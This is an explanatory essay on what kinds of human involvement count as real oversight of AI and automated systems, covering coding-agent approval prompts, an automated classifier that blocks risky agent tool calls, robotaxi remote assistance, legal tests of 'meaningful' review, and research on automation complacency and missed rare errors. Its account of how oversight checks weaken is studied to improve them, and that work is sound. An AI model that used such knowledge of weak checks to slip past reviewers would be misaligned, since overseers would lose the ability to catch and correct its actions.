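# Which Kinds of Human Involvement Amount to Oversight of an AI System

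## Five roles people play around an automated system

Human oversight of an AI system means giving people the task of watching what the system does and stepping in to prevent or repair harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems because technical safeguards leave some risk behind. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by how much less likely and less severe harm becomes. Following that approach, oversight here means human involvement that demonstrably prevents, stops or corrects a system's harmful outcomes. Nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping, is a human role that exists on paper or on screen but hardly changes what happens. Organisations describe both as having "a human in the loop", so the phrase doesn't tell readers which one a system has.

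A programmer asks a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on request, to fix a failing test. The agent reads a few files, then stops and shows a command it proposes to run on the programmer's machine. The programmer presses a key to allow it. Half a minute later the agent proposes an edit to a file, and the programmer allows that too. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default in early 2026. Every file write and every command needed approval, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The programmer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, and users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

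Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an account of how the robotaxi company uses remote staff, gives the example of a driverless taxi that stops at a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The car's software sends a question about which lane the cones close to a worker in an operations centre, perhaps in another country. The worker looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. The software compares the answer with its own sensor data and may reject it. The worker then moves on to a request from another car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, so nearly all of the cars are driving without anyone watching them.

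Both people are "in the loop", but the phrase is misleading because it hides a different limitation in each job. The programmer can veto every command but may have stopped reading them. The remote worker has to read a question to answer it, but has no veto and never hears about the junction where the software was confident and wrong. Judging whether either job is oversight requires a more precise description of it and some background on the systems involved.

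### Agents, cars and posts

The term "AI agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows this by comparing companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses what the definitions have in common, defining an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. The environment might be a web browser, a company's database or a programmer's laptop.

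An agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that searches the web or deletes a file. A tool call is the model output that triggers a tool to run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives a view of the current state, decides on an action, executes it through a tool, observes the result and updates its plan. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sits between the model's output and the tool, so it can hold a call back until a person has looked at it. The tool call is a natural place to put a human because the person can still stop an action that may be hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

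The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that defines levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the system immediately when needed. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The person in the driver's seat may look away at Level 3 but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help.

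Driverless taxis and trucks are Level 4 systems, which affects the role of their remote staff. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving companies about these workers, and seven companies' replies are public. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if a remote specialist doesn't answer a driverless truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. The specialist helps the truck continue its trip, but Aurora's case for safety does not depend on the specialist replying.

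Content moderation works at a different scale, because a large platform receives far more posts than its staff could read. A typical pipeline begins with a classifier, a model that scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores and leaves up those with low scores. Posts in between go into a queue for a human moderator to decide, along with posts that users report. Someone whose post is removed can appeal to another reviewer, often a person. If a post scores low and no user reports it, no moderator sees it.

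### What separates the roles

The human roles around an automated system differ in who acts first, whether the system waits for the person, and whether the person sees every case or only a selection.

In **teleoperation**, a person directly controls the machine or software from a distance. The person chooses each action before the system carries it out, and so sees every action. The role lasts only as long as the session.

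An **approval gate** is a point at which the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve or reject it. The person sees every action of the kinds the gate covers, which may be all commands or only a short list of dangerous ones. The programmer with the permission prompts has this role. May Mobility's reply to Markey describes a similar gate in driving, where remote staff approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

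With **exception handling**, the system works alone and passes to a person only the cases that it, or a rule, marks as difficult, so the person doesn't choose which cases to see. The system may or may not wait for the person's decision. A moderation queue, for example, may hold a post back until someone decides, or leave it up in the meantime. A Waymo car keeps trying to resolve a request after sending it, and according to Waymo's reply, the software resolves "a vast majority" of requests before any worker answers. The worker with the traffic cones is an exception handler. The industry calls this job remote assistance, meaning that a person at a distance answers a vehicle's question or gives it advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself.

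In a **post-hoc audit**, a person examines a system's actions or decisions after they have taken effect. The auditor usually sees only a random sample, the cases that led to complaints, or those that ended in a crash.

In **passive monitoring**, the system also acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches it live and is expected to step in if needed. In principle the person sees everything, but nothing signals when to step in, so the person has to notice that themselves.

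| Role | AI agents | Driving | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A user takes over the agent's browser and finishes a purchase by hand | A Tesla operator drives a stuck robotaxi at low speed | A moderator deletes messages by hand in a live chat |
| Approval gate | A coding agent waits for a yes before it runs a command | A May Mobility worker approves a manoeuvre outside pre-approved behaviour | An account ban takes effect only when a moderator confirms it |
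| Exception handling | An automated check blocks several actions, and the user has to decide | A Waymo worker says which lane the cones close | A moderator decides posts with middling classifier scores |
| Post-hoc audit | An engineer reads the log of last night's agent session | Tesla staff review selected remote sessions every week | A reviewer hears an appeal against a removal |
| Passive monitoring | A user watches an agent's activity log beside an off-switch | A driver watches the road while a Level 2 system steers | An employee watches a live stream that airs without delay |

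Several of these roles appear under other names in the engineering literature on agents. Zhou and colleagues list three common patterns in deployed systems: approval before execution (the approval gate), review after execution (the audit), and escalation, where the agent runs alone until a risk signal halts it (exception handling).

One worker can hold several roles in a shift. Tesla's reply to Markey describes operators who connect to a vehicle only when they receive a request for help, which is exception handling. They can then send the car advice or change its path. As a last resort they may drive it directly at up to 10 miles per hour, which is teleoperation. One role can also contain another. When a Motional vehicle meets an ambiguous scene, it stops and sends a proposed plan to its remote centre, where a worker approves or replaces it. This places an approval gate inside exception handling.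 Motional's reply adds that the vehicle will not carry out an approved plan if it detects an obstacle in the path.

A change of settings can move a person from one role to another without a change of job. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for new sessions on several of its plans. An automated classifier now checks each tool call in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic, the manual prompts return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, though the agent may also ask the user directly after a single block. The programmer in the opening sketch was at an approval gate under the old default and is an exception handler under the new one, but an organisation could report "a human in the loop" in both cases.

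Job titles are also an unreliable guide. Waymo insists that its remote staff give advice and do not drive. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of autonomous vehicles, rejects the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He considers them drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. He has a point, since in the most complex scenes a Waymo worker can propose the exact path, which the car follows if it accepts. By the three facts, however, the job is still exception handling, because the software starts the exchange, chooses the cases and keeps control of the car. The difference has practical consequences. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer climbed in and drove the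 car out of the way.

### Loops and levels

The "loop" in "human in the loop" is a control loop, in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and senses again. A human is *in* the loop if the cycle cannot complete without that person. A human is *on* the loop if the cycle runs by itself while the person watches and can interrupt it. A human is *out of* the loop if the system runs without either kind of involvement. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for the highest of its four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the application only assists and cannot start anything further until a user confirms.

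Approval gates and teleoperation put a person in the loop, and passive monitoring puts a person on the loop. The other two roles don't fit either term well. An exception handler is in the loop only for the cases that reach them. The robotaxi company Zoox uses the phrase this way in its reply to Markey, which says its remote staff are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends them a request. The same letter describes their department as monitoring the fleet, which sounds more like being on the loop. An auditor comes in after the cycle has finished and can only undo its results or change the next cycle. The two terms reflect only one of the three facts, whether the system waits.

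Sheridan and Verplank (1978) had already proposed a finer scale, with ten levels of automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. In the wording that became standard, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

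A single ladder of this kind assigns one level of automation to a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level. These are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A moderation system may automate the analysis of posts almost completely while leaving every removal to a person. According to the paper, automation also changes the work people do, not just the amount of it, so a designer who automates a function also redesigns the human's job.

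Agents now have scales of their own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of companies' in-house agents, traces a line from the undersea scale through the SAE levels to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which it adopts. Those levels take their names from the user's part:

- As **operator**, the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand.
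- As **collaborator**, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over its work.
- As **consultant**, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- As **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for a consequential action.
- As **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and can do nothing else.

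Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each step.

All these scales record who does what, which a regulator or a buyer has good reason to ask about, but none records whether the person has any effect. Level 5 of the undersea scale, where the computer acts if the human approves, covers both a reviewer who studies each proposal and one who has approved the last two hundred by reflex. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is *designed* to operate without its user, and they leave open how to keep an approver from "meaningless rubber stamping". A step on the scale may also make little difference to risk. In one of their examples, one agent can earn money entirely by itself, while another, at the approver level,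 needs the user's approval. They point out that the two carry similar risks if a single easy approval lets the second agent do the same thing.

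## Setting the test: what must be true for a person to count as an overseer

A test that separates a careful reviewer from one who approves by reflex must cover both the reviewer's situation and what happens to the harmful actions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address the first in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective at it only if four conditions hold.

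### Four conditions

The person needs causal power, meaning that some action open to them would change the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button doesn't give them this power, and neither do reports that their organisation ignores. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes a case from 2020. The British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm, so the grades would still have gone out even if its members had understood every flaw in the model.

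The person also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. Judges in the Basque Country receive a score from a tool that estimates the likelihood of severe violence by a partner, and they have the authority to disagree with the score. But TechDispatch reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret it, and in some cases followed the tool without questioning it.

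Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. That person may have working controls, good training and good intentions, and still miss the moment to act. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. A worker who slams the stop button by reflex as a factory robot is about to injure someone still meets the condition, because it doesn't require slow deliberation.

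A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to TechDispatch, they had the theoretical power and understanding to override them, but management rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Staff could fail this condition without wishing the claimants harm. A recruiter faces a milder conflict if they must both invite the strongest candidates and correct unfair rankings.

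According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to settle how much is enough in a given setting. They leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because an admissions tool and a factory robot call for different powers. A manager can therefore use the conditions to identify a role in which oversight can't be effective because one of them is plainly absent, but not to work out whether a role that partly meets all four stops half of the harmful actions or one in fifty.

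### From conditions to a catch rate

The catch rate is the share of all harmful actions that the person actually stops or corrects. It is the product of four links:

**catch rate = coverage × detection × probability that the person acts × probability that the action takes effect in time**

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a person while the harm can still be prevented or repaired. Detection is the share of those that the person recognises as harmful. The third link is the probability that the person acts after recognising the harm, since a reviewer may see a problem and let it through. The last is the probability that the intervention works in time.

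The multiplication is exact even if the links depend on each other, as long as each share counts only the cases that got through the previous link. An organisation breaks this rule if it measures detection on ordinary cases and then multiplies the result by the coverage of a queue that holds only difficult cases.

The four conditions affect different links. Causal power determines whether an intervention takes effect. Knowledge mostly affects detection. A loss of self-control can prevent detection, because the person has stopped looking, or action, because they cannot respond. Poor intentions harm action most, although a reviewer with a quota will probably also look less carefully. Coverage depends largely on the system's design and the rule that selects cases, so even an ideal overseer may have no influence over it.

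People also make mistakes when they intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. A wrongful override is an intervention that replaces a correct system decision with a wrong one, and its cost has to come off the total:

**net benefit = (harmful actions caught × harm avoided per catch) − (wrongful overrides × cost per override)**

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to make changes to customers' accounts. The numbers here are invented. In one week the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, such as closing the wrong account. The bank is comparing two roles. At an approval gate, a clerk must approve every action. With exception handling, a rule sends 50 unusual-looking actions to a specialist, and the agent goes ahead with any that the specialist hasn't answered within ten minutes.

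| | Approval gate | Exception handling |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the person sees | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmful actions that reach the person | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Harmful actions the person recognises | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Harmful actions the person acts on | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Interventions that work in time | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| **Catch rate** | **20%** | **15%** |
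| Wrongful overrides | 20 | 5 |

The clerk sees all 20 harmful actions but recognises few of them, while the specialist is good at the job but never sees 15 of them. In both roles, three of the four links look fairly strong, but the catch rate is still poor because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. Neither role can catch more than five harmful actions until its weakest link improves.

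This matters when the bank decides what to fix. If it trains the specialist to recognise every harmful action that arrives, the expected catch rises from 3 to 3.75. If it instead rewrites the rule so that twice as many harmful actions arrive, the expected catch rises to 6. Doubling any link would double the catch rate, but a link already at 80% can't double, so the weakest link has the most room to improve.

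The ranking of the two roles also depends on costs. If each harmful action costs the bank €500 and each wrongful override costs €50, the gate is worth €1,000 a week (4 × €500 minus 20 × €50) and exception handling is worth €1,250 (3 × €500 minus 5 × €50). Exception handling is worth more despite its lower catch rate, even before counting the wages of the gate clerk, who reads twenty times as many proposals. The gate becomes the better choice once a harmful action costs more than fifteen times as much as a wrongful override. Because harmful actions are rare, the gate clerk makes five wrongful overrides for every harmful action caught, even though the clerk rejects only about 2% of the 980 harmless actions.

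The example treats all harmful actions as equally bad, but real ones differ in severity. An actual calculation should weight each action by the damage it would do, because correcting four typing errors doesn't make up for letting one account be emptied.

A person counts as an overseer if evidence shows that they stop or correct enough harm to matter in that setting, and that the good they do by catching errors outweighs the harm they do by wrongly overriding the system. The threshold will differ between a shopping assistant and a self-driving truck. In either case, the organisation has to supply evidence of how the person performs, not just a description of their role. For example, it can place known errors among real cases and count how many the reviewer finds.

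### What legal tests examine and what they presume

In the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable its overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output over other available evidence. *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

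These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that they were postponed by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it deals with quality management. The European Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so most systems will never face these duties.

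Nearly every item on the Article 14 list concerns what the overseer is *able* to do. A provider could satisfy them all while the overseer catches nothing, and the list sets no minimum share of harmful outputs that must reach a person. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a similar gap. The Act requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, and an overseer who is aware of it may still fail to resist it. Enforcement will also be hard, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

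Sterz and colleagues see a stronger requirement in the opening paragraph of Article 14, under which people must be able to "effectively" oversee the system. They read this as setting a minimum level of effectiveness for the measures, which they expect courts will have to define. On that reading, a court could ask about the whole chain. The Act already specifies coverage for one use, remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this rule disproportionate.

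Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company may avoid this restriction by adding a human reviewer, which gives it a reason to add one who does very little.

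The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that companies could circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR if the score counted only as preparation.

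The SCHUFA test is based on how closely the final decision follows the system's output. Close agreement is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure oversight. A loan officer who agrees with a highly accurate score 98% of the time might still be catching most of its errors, and one who disagrees a fifth of the time might be adding new ones. An agreement rate is hard to interpret without comparing it with the system's error rate.

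In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at a reviewer's work, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, reports that Uber failed to show that this work was much more than symbolic. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop". The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* lists among the court's findings that the decision was based solely on automated processing. This test is the closest of those here to the catch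 rate, because Uber had to produce evidence that its reviewers did something.

UK law distinguishes real from symbolic human involvement. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not otherwise define what makes involvement meaningful, so regulators and courts will largely have to decide.

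California's privacy regulator is more specific in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses already using such technology must follow from January 2027. The rules count a human as involved only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The second requirement goes further than the list in Article 14 because it concerns what the reviewer does as well as what they could do. But a reviewer could meet it without catching any errors.

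| Legal test | What it examines | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to detect errors; authority and means to act | Harmful cases reach the overseer, who then uses these abilities |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether final decisions depart from the system's output | Departures from the output are improvements |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | Evidence that reviewers investigated and could change the result | A real investigation finds the errors |
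| UK Act of 2025 | Whether involvement is "meaningful", given the role of profiling | Depends on how courts and regulators fill in the term |
| California's rules | Ability to interpret, actual review, authority to change the decision | Careful review finds the errors, and corrections arrive in time |

None of these tests directly counts wrongful overrides. The links they assume are also the ones that tend to fail in practice. TechDispatch lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight, and several match entries in the right-hand column. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. A system can be highly uncertain about a case and still carry on because nobody gave it a way to escalate, so coverage fails without anyone noticing.

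Explanations may not always improve oversight. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools" as a way to help people read output correctly, but TechDispatch cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A simple explanation may make a bad recommendation more persuasive, so people are less likely to notice the error.

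A person with authority on paper may also be unable to use it in practice, and an inspector who read only their job description would miss this. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the right to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

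The supervisor's paper advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should by default treat the system as if it operated autonomously, and design the oversight accordingly. This default places the burden of proof on the same party as the Amsterdam court did.

### The case against requiring oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that many oversight rules do more harm than good. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without any human, and others stress that officials must keep their discretion. In his view, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask; they miss the system's errors and also override it when it is right. He argues that the policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can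 answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it.

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, illustrates the second part. It sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes. According to TechDispatch, many doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. The expected human check had become a reason to deploy a system that wasn't ready. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the irony that organisations often buy such systems to improve on human judgement, then rely on the same humans to notice when the system is wrong.

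Green would move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency relies on human oversight, it would have to show that people can perform the oversight it proposes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed, and that critics and defenders have both argued without a clear idea of what effective oversight is. In some studies people identified a system's errors, and design can make this more likely. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a known minimum probability. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This combination was more accurate for certain tasks. Once the conditions for effectiveness are explicit, an organisation can check whether a role meets them and redesign it if it doesn't.

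Both positions make the value of oversight depend on evidence, but they differ over what to do while that evidence is missing. Green's position is safer, because an agency that presumes its reviewers are effective has little reason to check, and the people affected by its decisions are harmed if it is wrong. His evidence doesn't show that every human check fails, though, and a particular system may well differ from the average across studies.

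His point about legitimacy also holds when the catch rate is good, because overseeing individual decisions cannot settle whether the system should be making them at all. The catch rate itself depends on how someone has defined "harmful". If a lender's system and its human reviewer both treat an excessive interest rate as correct, the reviewer will never flag it and the measured catch rate will look excellent.

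### Accountability and dignity

A person can be given a role for reasons other than preventing harm. The legal study *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes correcting errors from several other roles, including providing someone to hold accountable and protecting the dignity of the people affected. These roles can justify involving a person even when that person catches only a small share of errors.

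Accountability means having to explain and justify a decision. It may improve oversight, since people who expect to answer for their work may pay closer attention. But Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the explanation. Blaming a person for a failure also doesn't show that they could have prevented it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact.

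The four conditions help show who should answer for what. If moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, an employee who has four seconds per case and no usable way to object is not responsible for the errors that get through, but the manager who set the pace may be. An organisation can name that manager as accountable for the whole system without pretending that the manager checks individual decisions.

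The argument from dignity concerns how an organisation treats people while it decides about them. Article 22 of the GDPR partly reflects this. When an automated decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person affected has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the result. Uber's drivers lost their income without anyone hearing their side. A driver could reasonably object to that even if the fraud system were nearly always right and a hearing would change only one decision in a hundred.

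A hearing of this kind can be worth having even if it catches few of the system's errors, but the person who listens must be able to change the outcome. An applicant who explains their circumstances to an employee who can't has not really had a hearing. A bank that offers such hearings should describe them as a right of appeal, and should count them as protection against the system's errors only if it can show that they correct some.

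## Estimating what people will notice: research on automation complacency

In the worked example, the bank clerk recognised a quarter of the harmful actions on the screen. That figure was invented, so anyone judging a real role needs a better starting point. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how much people notice in this kind of work, including radar operators, radiologists and, more recently, people who review AI suggestions. Much of their research concerns automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.

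### The flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss things. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail the main experiment, in which 24 adults took part.

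Each person had three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. Software did most of the third job, watching four gauges for faults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, one gauge drifted off centre. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software fixed it within four seconds. If the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to spot it and press a key. The experimenters told everyone beforehand that the software wasn't completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed.

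In the constant condition, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of the participants, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. In the variable condition, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

Detection in the two conditions didn't differ significantly during the first block. By the fifth block, people in the variable condition were spotting more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while detection in the constant condition stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off to simulate a catastrophic failure. People in the constant condition then improved, but they still caught fewer faults than those in the variable condition.

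The 1992 report rules out several simpler explanations. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand. The variable group didn't do better by neglecting the joystick or the fuel, or by taking longer to respond. Within the constant condition, people were not significantly more watchful when the software caught only 9 of the 16 faults than when it caught 14, which surprised the researchers. The researchers think people settle on a fixed view of a machine that behaves the same way every time, and then stop testing that view.

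When watching the gauges was the only task, complacency disappeared. Detection was "very efficient", and the pattern of reliability had no effect on it. The problem in the simulator therefore came from other tasks competing for attention. The same problem may affect the programmer with the permission prompts, who is usually in the middle of other work when a prompt appears.

The experiment is a limited guide to current AI because software that misses one fault in eight is poor by present standards. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but they didn't test that.

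### Experts, practice and training

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They conclude that complacency appears when an automated task competes with manual tasks for a person's attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that automation bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention when a machine is doing part of the job.

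If these findings are correct, making overseers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act intends, will achieve little by itself, and an organisation can't assume its senior staff are immune.

Complacency explains only some of what reviewers miss. Even a reviewer who is trying hard will miss errors if they have to watch for a long time or if errors are very rare.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step.

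*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, describes an experiment in which detection accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. The same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, appeared in many later experiments. The drop is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Under very demanding conditions, it can begin within the first few minutes.

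People may miss more signals because they have become worse at telling a signal from the background, or because they now want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these by using false alarms as well as hits. The measure of a person's ability to discriminate is

**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose that early in a shift a reviewer flags 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. Then d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. Two hours later the same reviewer flags 60% of the harmful actions and 3% of the harmless ones, so d′ is 0.25 + 1.88, which is again about 2.1. The reviewer can discriminate as well as before but has become more reluctant to raise an alarm.

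In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with hits over time, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are and adjust their expectations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people seem to get worse at telling signals from non-signals only in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are faint, events come quickly, or the person has to hold information in memory. A manager who sees a reviewer's wrongful overrides fall over a shift might think the reviewer is becoming more skilled, when the reviewer has only become more reluctant to object and is also stopping fewer harmful actions.

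People also detect fewer signals when the harmless events around them come faster, and their detection rate falls more steeply over time. Irregular timing makes this worse because people can't rest between events. An activity log in which an AI agent records several tool calls a second, in uneven bursts, has both features. The evidence on complex displays is mixed. In some experiments, people watched many sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Laboratory results with simple dials may therefore overstate how quickly detection declines when people watch something more interesting.

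### Rare errors

A radar blip can vanish before the operator notices it, but an action proposed at an approval gate stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Airport baggage screeners and radiologists work the same way, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, and they still miss a lot when targets are rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among other everyday objects in artificial images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. The images were no harder, so the fourfold rise came from the rarity of the tools.

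The effect also occurs among professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped images with known cancers into the normal workload of breast screening specialists, where cancer is rare, and compared the results with a session in which cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of their study, reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. About 12% of the cancers were hard enough to miss in either setting, and rarity accounts for most of the other misses in the clinic.

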